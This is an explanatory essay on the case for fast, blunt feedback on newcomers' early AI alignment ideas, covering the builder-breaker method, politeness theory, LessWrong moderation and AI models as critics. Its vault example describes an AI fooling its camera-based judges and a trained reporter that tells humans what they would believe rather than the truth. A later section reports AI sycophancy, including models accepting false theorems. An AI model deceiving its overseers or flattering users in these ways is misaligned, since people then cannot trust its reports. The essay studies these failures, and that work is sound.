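# Arguments for fast, blunt feedback on early alignment ideas

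## What counts as fast, blunt feedback on an early alignment idea

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Much of the difficulty comes from training, because developers reward a model for outputs that human judges approve of, and judges can approve bad outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI runs the vault to protect a diamond, and humans judge its plans by what the camera will show. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, looks as good to them as a plan that stops the thief.

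Proposals for making AI systems safe usually start as early ideas, which nobody has yet worked out, tested or written up in full. An early idea may be a remark over lunch, a page in a shared document or a short forum post. Christiano and colleagues give an example from their own work: "Maybe we could only label data points we're confident about?" Researchers could develop that sentence into a dozen different training schemes.

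Anyone can have an early idea, but the argument about tone mostly concerns newcomers, people who have recently begun to work on alignment and have little standing in the field. Many are students or engineers changing career. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has written about the kinds of proposal newcomers tend to start with. They most want a verdict from senior researchers, an informal label for people with enough experience in alignment that others seek and defer to their judgement.

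People give and receive this feedback in mentoring programmes, at conferences, in comments on Google documents and on a few websites. The main sites are LessWrong, a public discussion site that hosts much of the field's informal writing, and the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site with tighter control over who may post. LessWrong readers tend to expect finished essays, so people with rougher ideas often post a short note, try a Discord chat server, or put a warning such as "half-baked idea" at the top. As of 2023, LessWrong also had a button for requesting feedback from its staff, but it required at least 100 points of karma, the site's measure of reputation, so first-time posters, who have no karma, couldn't use it.

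### The builder-breaker method

Alignment researchers run plenty of experiments on current models, but many proposals concern systems more capable than any that exist. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another, and that clear warnings might come only when the danger is close. When nobody can run the decisive experiment, people have to argue about how it would turn out. The field also lacks an agreed body of theory to argue from, so a critic can't just refer a newcomer to a textbook.

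The builder-breaker method gives this arguing some structure. One party, the builder, proposes a solution, and another, the breaker, looks for a case in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues say it fills a role for them like that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. One round on the vault problem goes like this:

1. The builder proposes adding a "reporter" to the vault's AI, a component that answers questions about what the AI knows. Humans train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones.
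2. The breaker supplies a test case. Suppose the AI and the humans represent the world in different ways, each with its own network of linked probabilities.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get, which translates the AI's picture of events into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. It works out what a human watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
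5. The builder may object that the scenario is implausible, and may press the breaker for details.

The good reporter and the bad one give identical answers on the easy cases, so training favours neither. When a fake video is convincing, the bad one reports that the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for lay readers, compares the outcome to a coin flip, because nothing makes the AI report the truth rather than what the questioner believes. The builder must make a new proposal if they cannot answer the breaker's counterexample; otherwise the breaker has to find another one.

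Rough ideas are welcome in this method. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of schemes at once, and the builder fills in details only if that proves hard, so criticism comes before much work has gone in. Both may stay vague as long as either could be more precise if asked.

The standard is also very strict, because a single plausible failure rules out a proposal, however unlikely that failure is. When a breaker says "this fails", they therefore mean something like "I can describe a world in which this fails", which is a much weaker claim than "this is useless". Christiano and colleagues themselves thought that some of the simplest approaches would play a part in a practical attempt at alignment. A newcomer who doesn't know which standard the breaker is applying can easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one.

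The builder also gets to reply, so a senior researcher who posts one line under a proposal and never returns has completed only part of a round. The method doesn't require hostility. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay prompted by the vault report, treats the exchange as a cooperative game because safety researchers on both sides share a goal, and compares it to the ordinary method of philosophy.

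### Five properties of a reply

People who argue about "blunt feedback" often mean different things by it. Fast feedback arrives soon after the idea is put forward, before much work has gone into it. Terse feedback uses few words, whatever its tone. Blunt feedback states a negative verdict without softening it with praise, hedges, apologies or other wording meant to spare the recipient's feelings. Harsh feedback shows contempt or attacks the person. Feedback can also vary in whether it gives a reason.

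Take an invented early idea. A newcomer proposes to train a second AI to report flaws in the first. Human checkers will reward the second AI for every flaw they can confirm, and the developers will release the first AI once the second has nothing left to report. A senior researcher thinks this fails, for much the same reason as the reporter in the vault, and answers the same afternoon:

"This won't work. You reward the second AI only for flaws that people can confirm, so it has no reason to report the ones they can't."

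That reply is fast, terse and blunt, but it gives a reason and is not harsh. Each version below keeps the verdict and changes one property.

| Property changed | The reply |
|---|---|
| Speed | The same two sentences, four months later, when the newcomer has already built and trained the second AI. |
| Length | "This won't work. Suppose the first AI has one flaw that your checkers can confirm and another that is beyond them. The second AI earns a reward for reporting the visible flaw and nothing for reporting the hidden one. With enough training it gets good at finding whatever convinces a checker. On visible flaws that looks just like honesty. On hidden ones it reports nothing, and you take its silence for a clean bill of health." |
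| Softening | "Thank you for sharing this. Having one AI check another is a natural thing to try, and I'm sorry to be discouraging, but I don't think it will work. You reward the second AI only for flaws that people can confirm, so it has no reason to report the ones they can't." |
| Hostility | "This won't work, as you'd know if you had bothered to read anything first. You reward the second AI only for flaws that people can confirm, so it has no reason to report the ones they can't." |
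| Reason | "This won't work." |

The separation is imperfect. Softening adds words, so the softened version is longer, and the last version is shorter because it leaves out the reason. Hedges are also hard to classify. "I'm about 70 per cent sure this won't work" is part of the verdict, rather than softening, if the critic really is about 70 per cent sure.

The reason comes last in the table, but it matters more than that suggests because it lets a newcomer reply. For example, the newcomer might propose that the second AI teach the checkers enough to see the hidden flaw for themselves. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar strategy for the vault, in which AI helps humans understand more of what is happening, and conclude that it too fails in the worst case. Even so, the discussion has progressed. If the critic says only "This won't work", the newcomer has nothing to answer and can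 judge the verdict only by the critic's standing.

### Speaking baldly

Linguists have studied softening for decades. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) tried to explain why people construct polite remarks in such similar ways across languages. Their explanation uses the idea of "face", a term they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, a University of Southampton teaching page, compares it to what English speakers mean by saving or losing face. Brown and Levinson call people's desire for others to approve of their values and opinions "positive face". HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) lists criticism and disagreement among the acts that threaten it.

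University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) sets out the options of someone with a criticism as a tree. They can keep quiet. They can go "off record" and hint, so that nobody can hold them to a particular meaning, as in "Have you thought about what your checkers can see?" They can go on record with some repair to the other person's face, as in the softened reply above. Blunt feedback is the fourth option, speaking "bald on record", which means making the criticism in the most direct and unambiguous way, with no repair.

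Brown and Levinson describe three situations in which speaking baldly is not a lapse of manners. In the first, urgency or efficiency matters more than face and both sides accept this, as when someone shouts "Watch out!" or one carpenter asks another for the nails. In the second, the threat to face is slight or the remark plainly serves the listener, such as a warning that his wig has slipped. In the third, the speaker has far more power than the listener and need not care, like a master ordering wine from his butler. A senior researcher's bald no to a newcomer could fit any of these situations, and much of the disagreement over blunt feedback is about which one applies.

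Bald speech and contempt are also separate categories in linguistics. Lancaster University's *Strategies* presents the linguist Jonathan Culpeper's classification of rudeness, which inverts Brown and Levinson's scheme. It separates being direct and concise where face still matters from scorn, ridicule and belittling. Another category, withholding politeness where people expect it, such as failing to say thank you for a present, makes it harder to draw a firm line between unsoftened and hostile. A newcomer who expected thanks for a week's thinking may feel slighted without them, whatever the critic meant. Directness alone doesn't determine how much a remark offends, either. Culpeper cites two studies of impolite remarks, neither conclusive. In one, fairly direct and fairly indirect remarks both tended to cause more offence, while the other found differences depending on whether the people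 involved were close or distant.

### Hard cases

A fast, courteous no is the easiest reply to classify because it is fast but not blunt. The softened reply in the table, sent the same afternoon, spares the newcomer the same four months as the blunt one, so any argument for speed supports it equally well.

A long, contemptuous essay is blunt and harsh, but it may also be the most informative reply a newcomer ever gets, because a contemptuous critic can still be thorough. However, a critic who spends an evening writing one can't use lack of time as an excuse for being uncivil.

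A critic can use words of praise to express contempt, as in "What a wonderfully fresh approach! I'm sure nobody has ever thought of asking an AI to check an AI." Culpeper calls this sarcasm or mock politeness. It is harsh but not blunt, because the critic never states the verdict outright.

The hardest case is a single line that names the exact flaw, and mathematics has a famous example. In 1908 the Göttingen Royal Society of Sciences offered the Wolfskehl Prize, 100,000 marks, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Amateurs sent in many attempts, and Corry, in *Fermat History*, reports that more than a thousand false proofs were published between 1908 and 1912 alone. Edmund Landau, a leading number theorist who came to Göttingen in 1909, had to answer the entrants. According to Corry, he had a standard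 reply printed that thanked the sender for the manuscript, left blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and stated that the mistake invalidated the proof. A student then read the manuscript and filled in the blanks. Simon Singh (1997) tells the same story in *Fermat's Last Theorem*, with hundreds of printed cards and dozens of confused proofs arriving each month. Both accounts are later retellings. Corry calls the form well known but cites no surviving copy, so the practice seems well established, though its exact wording is a little less certain.

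Landau's form was terse and blunt, but it gave a precise reason. Apart from the thanks, it had no softening, but it also showed no contempt. His Göttingen colleague Felix Klein was contemptuous. Corry relates that Klein, in a well-known textbook, described the flood of proofs with open disgust and dismissed the senders as people with no idea of the problem's serious mathematical nature. Both men gave the same verdict on the same sort of work, but only Landau told senders where to look.

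As a model for feedback on early ideas, though, the form has limits. It came after the work was done, so it could spare the sender only whatever effort they might have wasted next. A reader can reject a proof by citing the page and line of a false step, but a three-sentence proposal about a second AI may have no line that is simply wrong. Even in mathematics, an error that invalidates a draft can sometimes be fixed. Checkers found a flaw in Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, and Wiles repaired it and went on to collect the prize in 1997. Landau saved time mostly by handing the reading to students. Adding a kind sentence to the form would have taken him almost no effort, because the printer only had to set it once.

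### Combat and nurture

Whether a reply seems hostile depends partly on what the people present are used to. In *Conversational Cultures*, an essay much discussed on LessWrong, Ruby (2018) contrasted two sets of expectations, called Combat and Nurture. Ruby based Combat Culture on an orthodox Jewish high school in Australia that Ruby attended, where pupils spent one to three hours each morning arguing with a study partner over the meaning of difficult passages of the Talmud. *Appendix 1* describes Combat Culture as fairly blunt and direct, sometimes competitive, and with little effort devoted to feelings. In Nurture Culture, the participants' relationships and experience come first, so people filter more of what they say and may worry more about how a remark affects someone's reputation.

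Ruby's follow-up, *Combat vs Nurture Cultural Genesis*, describes the two cultures as fuzzy, overlapping clusters of behaviour. Later discussion split the contrast into two scales, one from adversarial to collaborative and the other for how much people care about each other's feelings. Two fencers at practice are both highly adversarial and highly caring, since each tries to win while being careful not to injure the other. The builder-breaker method, done well, could also be both.

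In *Appendix 3*, Ruby recommends softening one's phrasing, checking that one has understood, and mentioning what is good before what is mistaken. Ruby lists three things that are "not very Nurturing": an incredulous "How could anyone think that", a comment consisting only of the opinion that a post is really wrong, and several paragraphs explaining what the writer failed to account for. These have little in common on the five properties. The first is hostile, the second lacks a reason, and the third is long and full of reasons, but all three lack softening. Ruby acknowledges that such comments can be extremely valuable, and that softening makes speech more complicated and often less direct. In the Nurture view, softening is still worthwhile because people who fear for their reputation avoid the conversation or become less willing to change their minds.

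In the Talmud example, study partners are classmates who take turns attacking each other's readings. This relationship does not carry over easily to a newcomer and a senior researcher.

### The case and the charge

Defenders of blunt feedback argue that few people can judge an alignment proposal well, and that time those people spend softening a verdict takes away from research and from helping the next newcomer. They also argue that many early ideas fail for reasons experienced people already know, so an early no can save the proposer months. A blunt verdict is clear, while a hopeful learner may read praise and hedges as encouragement. Some recipients also ask for bluntness by declaring Crocker's rules, which allow others to give them information without regard to niceness.

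Critics reply that bluntness benefits the person giving the feedback, because it saves a senior researcher the effort of softening criticism and displays their rank. A quick verdict from someone others defer to can end work on an idea that deserved another week, and the proposer may be in no position to object. Learners who feel humiliated may stop listening, stop posting or leave the field. The critics give less weight to a newcomer's consent to blunt feedback when refusing would make the newcomer look fragile in front of people whose respect they need. They also question whether bluntness adds anything, since a courteous reply can be just as quick and identify the same flaw.

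## The argument that senior researchers have too little time to soften criticism

The argument is that few people can judge early alignment ideas well, many such ideas reach them, and softening a verdict takes time they could put to better use. If so, a senior researcher who adds thanks and apologies to every rejection makes someone else wait longer for an answer.

There are reasonable figures on how few senior researchers judge early alignment ideas and how many ideas they receive. The claims about the time it takes to soften criticism are much weaker, because they rest mostly on people's sense of how long a polite email takes to write.

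### Few judges, many ideas

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Stephen McAleese guessed the staff numbers of 70 technical organisations from their websites, LinkedIn and their publications. Readers thought the total was low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, where the dataset had 30. Another noticed that the figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

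Most technical AI safety staff are not senior researchers. John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), guessed from very limited data in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to plausibly useful work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth in technical staff at 21 per cent a year. At that rate, at most 39 per cent of the 2025 workforce, or about 230 people, could have been in the field five years earlier. Even if the count misses half the field, the total would be under 500 worldwide. Many of them specialise, and an expert on the internal workings of neural networks may have no special insight into a scheme for training honest AI.

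Demand for mentoring is easiest to see in applications to training programmes. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a research project. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, it received 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0, though the rise wasn't steady and cohort 7.0 drew only 878. Even that is more than seven times the 120 places announced in MATS's *Summer 2026*, for its largest programme so far. Applications are only an indirect measure of how many early ideas need feedback. The programme has 100 mentors, nearly one for each fellow, so the shortage falls on people who aren't admitted.

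Everyone else can post on LessWrong. Its staff review every new user's first submission and, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, publish the ones they reject in a separate section with their reasons. That job became much bigger in 2025. Around July, the moderator Raemon complained in *Raemon's Shortform* of 10 to 20 new users a day who thought they had discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A colleague's table showed about 8 a day, up from less than 1 earlier. Raemon was a little confused, because the morning queue usually held about 30 new users and sometimes 60, and the staff seemed to reject more than half of them, probably more than three quarters, as the work of language models. The table left out comments, and the staff sometimes put off the reviews, so both impressions could be right.

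None of these counts covers alignment proposals alone. But Justis Mills, who wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) for people in this situation, lists a new "framework for AI alignment" among the typical discoveries. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, reported that new content on the site had more than tripled and that much of it broke the rules on AI-written text. Lightcone blamed a jump in rejected posts in March 2025 on an especially flattering version of ChatGPT.

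By early 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer mystical posts and a more awkward kind, from people with a degree in another subject who wrote that they and ChatGPT had spent months on machine-learning experiments. These posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually lacked an explanation of why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate.

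People submit many alignment ideas, more than they did a few years ago. But moderators handle most of them, and the ones they reject never reach a senior researcher. The figures therefore don't measure how many proposals someone like Wentworth receives.

### An invented week

How much softening criticism reduces the number of ideas a senior researcher can answer depends on how long the rest of the work takes. In an invented example, a researcher sets aside 180 minutes a week for other people's ideas and takes 20 minutes to read each one and work out what is wrong with it. Writing a bare "This won't work" takes another 2 minutes, writing a verdict with a reason takes 8, and adding courtesy to that takes 3 more. The researcher can then answer about 8.2 ideas a week with bare verdicts, 6.4 with reasons, and 5.8 with reasons and courtesy. If reading and diagnosing each idea takes only 2 minutes,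 those figures rise to 45, 18 and about 13.8.

| Reply | Ideas a week, 20-minute diagnosis | Ideas a week, 2-minute diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 180 ÷ 22 = 8.2 | 180 ÷ 4 = 45 |
| Verdict with a reason | 180 ÷ 28 = 6.4 | 180 ÷ 10 = 18 |
| Verdict with a reason and courtesy | 180 ÷ 31 = 5.8 | 180 ÷ 13 = 13.8 |

When it takes a long time to work out what is wrong with an idea, being blunt saves little time overall. Dropping the courtesy lets a senior researcher answer only about one more newcomer every eleven days, because most of the week still goes on reading and thinking.

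When diagnosis is quick, adding courtesy means about four fewer newcomers get feedback each week, which is a real loss. But leaving out the reason for the criticism saves far more time, raising the number who get feedback from 18 to 45. Anyone who wants to save as much time as possible should therefore cut the explanation first, even though newcomers can learn from it. Few defenders of blunt feedback want that. Once they agree that a reason is worth 6 minutes of a senior researcher's time, they have accepted that some things justify reaching fewer newcomers, and they need an argument that courtesy isn't worth 3 minutes.

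The bare verdict also saves less time than it seems to, because people write back to ask why. If half of them do, and each answer takes 6 minutes, the number of verdicts a researcher can give in the same time falls from 45 to about 26.

Softening a reply may take more or less than 3 minutes. In the earlier table of replies, the softened reply about the second AI is 26 words longer than the blunt one, and most people can type 26 words in under a minute. But some people agonise over how to disappoint a stranger. If courtesy takes them 15 minutes, they answer 4.2 ideas a week instead of 6.4 when diagnosis is slow, and 7.2 instead of 18 when it is quick. The argument from time is a serious one for them, although a stock opening sentence might help them as much as permission to be blunt.

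The newer posts in LessWrong's queue probably weaken the argument further. An obviously confused post takes a minute or two to diagnose, but a plausible write-up of months of experiments takes much longer, so courtesy takes up a smaller share of the reviewer's time. Language models have made it easy to produce a proposal that looks worth reading, and the reader has to evaluate it before writing any reply, blunt or polite.

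### The supply argument

Another version of the argument rests on critics' incentives rather than their lack of time. Critics are mostly volunteers, and they do the work of writing a criticism while the author and other readers get most of the benefit. If a community adds a requirement, such as opening with something positive, critics will decide that some replies are no longer worth the effort. Some newcomers will then get no reply at all instead of the kind one the rule was meant to encourage.

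A modest form of this argument comes from Lizka, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit whose discussion forum has many of the same readers. Lizka argues that criticism can be extremely valuable and tends to be in short supply, and that requiring critics to present it in specific ways will probably stifle at least some valuable criticism. Lizka was initially very pro-criticism, but became more aware of its downsides and no longer believes that people should engage with all of it.

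This seems right, and the loss could easily be larger than in the invented week, where a courtesy rule reduces the number of replies the researcher can send by about a tenth when diagnosis is slow. If the same rule led one critic in four to stop replying altogether, the loss would be much greater. But Lizka doesn't estimate how many critics a rule puts off, so the size of the effect is a guess.

Lizka says criticism is in short supply because people find it hard to voice, for instance out of fear of repercussions. That applies much more to a newcomer with doubts about a senior researcher's agenda than to the senior researcher, who risks very little by telling a newcomer no.

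SocArXiv, an online archive of social-science papers, stopped taking most submissions about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, push authors towards other outlets and give the archive time to write a policy. This fits the supply argument in one respect, since the alternative to a quick reply can be no reply. But permission to be blunt would not have helped the moderators much, because their problem was the number of papers.

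At most, the supply argument shows that a community shouldn't require softening. It gives critics no reason to leave a verdict blunt when they could soften it with little effort. It also counts against a rule forbidding contempt, because some people write thorough criticism only when they are allowed to sneer, and such a rule loses their contributions just as a rule in favour of praise loses other people's. Anyone who wants to allow blunt feedback but forbid harsh feedback therefore needs a further reason, such as the effect of contempt on how many newcomers post anything.

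### Three envelopes

Cryptographers have had this problem for a long time. In *Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer* (1998), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he saw about two new ciphers from amateurs every week, and that the chance of any of them being secure was slim. Anybody can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves, but it's hard to invent one that the best cryptographers still can't break after years of trying. Those cryptographers are too busy to test every new cipher.

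Schneier retells a story from a cryptographer friend. An amateur kept pestering the friend with a cipher, changing something to fix it each time the friend broke it. After a few rounds, the friend had had enough. When the amateur next came for his opinion, the friend put three envelopes face down on the table and said each contained an attack on the cipher. He told the amateur to take one and read it, but not to come back until he had found the other two attacks, and nobody heard from the amateur again.

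This story illustrates the argument from time, since the expert has few hours to spare and the amateur can produce new versions faster than the expert can break them. The friend saved time by making the amateur do the next round of breaking himself, not by being blunt. He had already broken the cipher repeatedly, then found three more attacks and written them down. Thanking the amateur for coming would have taken a few more seconds.

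Schneier tells it as a story with a satisfying ending. Still, the amateur may have gone home to study, or he may have decided that cryptographers were unpleasant people and taken up something else. We only know that he stopped costing the friend time. (We also have the story second-hand, from a friend Schneier doesn't name.)

The method transfers imperfectly to alignment. An amateur who doubts an attack on a cipher can run it and see that it recovers the secret message. A claimed flaw in an early alignment idea usually rests on an argument about systems that nobody has built, so a newcomer told to find two more flaws may believe there aren't any and has no way to check.

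The memo may be the better model. Schneier wrote it once for every amateur who would send him a cipher. It explains what a stranger has to do before experts will look at a design and advises beginners to start by breaking other people's ciphers.

### Saving the time another way

If time is short, it makes sense to look for the largest savings. Lightcone Infrastructure rebuilt the screens LessWrong's moderators use to read new submissions and estimated that this cut their processing time by roughly 40 per cent. In the hypothetical week, dropping courtesy cuts the time per idea by about 10 per cent when diagnosis is slow and 23 per cent when it is quick.

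Reusable replies can save even more time. A researcher who diagnoses an idea in 2 minutes has usually seen it before, and so has probably answered it before. *Frank Feedback Given To Very Junior Researchers* (2021), by the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere, is one such reply. After giving two variations of the same feedback in quick succession, Sempere realised that both had much in common with his earlier feedback, so he wrote up the general template for others to use. One of its main messages is that the recipient is being too ambitious and has taken on too large a question.

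Mills's essay on awoken chatbots has a similar origin. Raemon had wished for one canonical post that would talk these new users out of their delusion, and Mills wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* in response. The essay is gentle rather than blunt. It promises not to demean the reader, sympathises with anyone whose post LessWrong has rejected, and hopes that they will stay and try again. Mills had to write this careful reply only once, and a moderator can now share it with a link.

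Courtesy takes up a large share of the researcher's time only when a flaw is quick to diagnose, and a stock reply is most likely to fit in those cases. Suppose that choosing a template and filling in the particulars takes the same 2 minutes as typing "This won't work". The researcher in the invented week still answers 45 ideas, and every newcomer gets a reason and a thank-you. Edmund Landau's form, with its blanks to fill in, worked in much the same way.

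A weakness of templates is that the recipient has to believe the template applies to them. Mills says that many manifestos written with language models include disclaimers about how this one is different. A general reply gives the writers of these manifestos nothing specific to consider, so the filled-in blank matters.

Public lists of common objections can save senior researchers even more time, because newcomers can read them without asking anyone. The lists work only if newcomers tend to suggest the same ideas, and by Wentworth's account they do. He guesses that about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help with aligning AI. One variant he mentions is using a second AI to report flaws in the first. When a reader asked why these ideas were bad, Raemon linked to Wentworth's series *Why Not Just...*, but warned that the takes were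 somewhat rough and not very comprehensive.

A commenter, Radford Neal, gave another reason to prefer writing. A newcomer who hears "that won't work because of Y" from a mentor may get used to accepting it, even if the reason is flawed, but a dismissal in a paper is easier to question. Readers can also dispute a list publicly. Under the same post, a researcher called evhub objected that the ideas weren't crazy or bad, and that he would tell a newcomer they were "entire research topics unto themselves". A newcomer who got a one-line rejection from Wentworth in private would not have seen that objection.

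### Letting peers do the breaking

The most thorough way to save senior researchers' time is to have newcomers criticise each other. In the summer of 2022, Wentworth trained about a dozen people through MATS. He had them split into teams to discuss and argue about ideas, and work through an exercise called the Alignment Game Tree, which follows plans to the points where they fail. In effect, they were playing the builder-breaker game. He also encouraged them to switch to new problems and strategies, and most did so several times.

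Wentworth thinks that most newcomers start with bad ideas. But he wrote in the comments that he gave the people he mentored fairly little feedback on their actual ideas, because he didn't want them to get into the habit of deferring to his judgement. He thinks it best to do the exercises with a peer group and consult more experienced people occasionally. He wants newcomers to end up looking for the holes in their own plans.

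The participants spent two days practising predicting what John Wentworth would say about an idea, and a third day doing the same for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. This was meant to give each of them an imaginary adviser, or "shoulder John". Wentworth judged that most groups shouldn't copy the exercise because it cost too much. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, worried that too many people already had a shoulder Eliezer, and that this had probably harmed alignment research on average because they pushed themselves to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth answered that he had chosen the framing to keep participants' own opinions separate from their imaginary adviser's. When he disagreed with participants, they sometimes replied that their shoulder John already had.

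Wentworth believed that the programme saved its participants years, but this was his own impression of people he had trained, and he called it very tentative. The exercises do give some reason to doubt that only a few people can judge an early idea. Experience helps a great deal in deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing, but finding one way it fails is easier, and a group of newcomers can often do it, particularly for the familiar ideas that take up so much of the experts' time. Such a group can also miss a flaw that a senior researcher would spot in a minute, or share the assumption that causes it, so its feedback is best used before a senior researcher's review and not as a substitute for it.

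### AI models as critics

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, makes AI models less useful as first readers, even though they cost almost nothing and can review any number of drafts. Mills attributes it to training on human approval, which makes a model very good at inferring from small clues what a particular user would like to hear. If someone writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery, the model responds like an admiring assistant.

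In Mills's experience, a model will rate anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 as "good". Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help, because it then criticises everything, which is no more useful than praising everything. Human critics can also be blunt without having any judgement, so a senior researcher's rejection is informative only if a better idea would have got a different answer.

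The author of *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), who posts as eggsyntax, is more hopeful and gives a procedure:

1. Open a strong model that has never discussed the idea, ideally from a new account, with memory and personalisation switched off.
2. Decide how much weight to give its answer before reading it.
3. Attach the project without revealing that it is your own, and ask how valid and how novel it is, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the author has been fooled.
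4. Do not take a critical answer back to the model that helped with the idea, since it will probably explain the criticism away.

The author should do this, and test the idea by experiment where possible, before asking busy people to look at it. The author should then send the shortest version they can write, with a link to the model's assessment, because scientists face an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs.

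The fourth step also matters for human critics. A newcomer can paste a senior researcher's two blunt sentences into the AI conversation that produced the idea and get a page of confident rebuttal within seconds, so a refusal ends the discussion less reliably than it used to.

Mills and eggsyntax based their advice on experience, but some studies have measured sycophancy in technical work. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems so that the statements to prove were false, then asked models to prove them. The best model tested, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29 per cent of the time. Models have advanced enormously since then, so the figure may not describe current ones. But a false theorem is an easy test because it contains a definite error, whereas an early alignment idea may only be vague or unpromising, which makes it easier for a model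 to flatter.

The evidence on the quality of AI feedback is better when a model assists a human critic. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul, Silberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, ran a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 peer reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. An AI system read the reviews and pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received this feedback, 27 per cent revised their reviews. This is encouraging for efforts to make criticism clearer and more civil, but it does not show that a model can tell a promising early idea from a poor one.

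A 2026 exchange on LessWrong gives a less flattering picture of AI writing. A user, Dagon, was arguing with Raemon about AI-written posts and had the model Opus 4.6 tighten a comment. Dagon at first thought the new version was an improvement, but Raemon found it almost free of content compared with the original, and another reader lost focus while reading it. After reading it more closely, Dagon agreed, and observed that the model's text looks good enough at first glance that people forget to examine it properly. This is one anecdote, but a newcomer reading an AI's critique of their own idea is in a similar position.

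In *gwern's Shortform*, gwern made the more ambitious proposal that LessWrong let authors request simulated comments on a draft from models imitating various users of the site. Under the policy in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), authors must put AI-written text in marked blocks, and LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score too high on its detector. This saves a great deal of time, but the detector estimates whether a machine wrote the text, so the site also rejects sound ideas in a chatbot's prose.

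A researcher could also type two blunt sentences and have a model add the thanks and encouragement, so that courtesy would take almost no time. But according to the same LessWrong policy, AI editing often adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and authors tend to miss the changes because they struggle to keep their attention on the prose. In a verdict, a stray qualifier can turn "this fails" into "this may face challenges". The researcher would have to check the result line by line, which takes longer than typing "thanks for sending this" by hand.

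## The argument that early refutation saves months of work

A senior researcher can reply to an idea in minutes, while the newcomer who proposed it may be about to spend months on it. If the idea is doomed for a reason the researcher already knows, the reply could save the newcomer half a year of work. This is a good argument for answering early ideas quickly, but it may have no bearing on whether to soften the answer.

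### Wentworth's five years

Wentworth makes the argument most fully in his 2022 post about newcomers' bad ideas. He argued that newcomers keep arriving at the same few ideas, so funding almost anyone willing to try alignment research means making correlated bets. He was answering people who compared such funding to venture capital, where a few big successes pay for everything else. They reasoned that funders are bad at spotting the successes in advance, so they should make many uncorrelated bets.

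Wentworth thinks about 75 per cent of newcomers from machine learning start with the idea of training an AI to help align AI. He says people who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until they stop appearing. Those who like theory often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave, or a cooperative version of it. His own first bad idea, in notes from about 2016 or 2017, was a cooperative version.

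He expects people to reach useful work sooner than his usual estimate of five years if they actively look for problems in their own plans, and later if they work out the details of one approach without asking whether it is the right one. Having a second or third idea also helps, because it makes a plan easier to give up. The people he trained through MATS seemed to him to have project ideas about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He introduces all of these as highly subjective and tentative impressions.

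Wentworth's estimate of three years is weak evidence for the argument. He had no comparison group, and he judged the participants by how good their ideas seemed to him after they had spent two days practising predicting what he would say, so they may have seemed better partly because they had learned his taste. One participant, in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, called the program a very good experience but guessed that Wentworth emphasises some skills more than other alignment researchers would. Participants also got most of their criticism from each other, so even if the estimate is right, a senior researcher's verdicts didn't save those three years.

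The five years cover everything a newcomer has to learn, and Wentworth doesn't estimate how much of that time goes to any single doomed idea. He spent about five years on related problems before he turned to alignment, and thinks this shortened his path by only three or four years. Much of the path is ordinary learning, which early refutation can't replace.

One reader, Nicholas Kross, described a case that fits the argument. Kross commented that someone at a conference had gone through Wentworth's likely objections with Kross, and that this and a chance meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky had led Kross to drop some bad ideas and study the main problems in more depth. Kross had realised that the ideas were whole research topics. This is one person's recollection and gives no figure for the time saved, but it shows that a conversation can be enough to turn someone away from a bad idea.

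Wentworth has since become much less hopeful about training people. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, he wrote that he had tried it to some extent and now saw no substitute for years of technical study. He thought progress on the hardest problems took roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. He didn't withdraw the three-year estimate, and both claims could be true, since someone who drops a bad idea quickly still has to find a good one.

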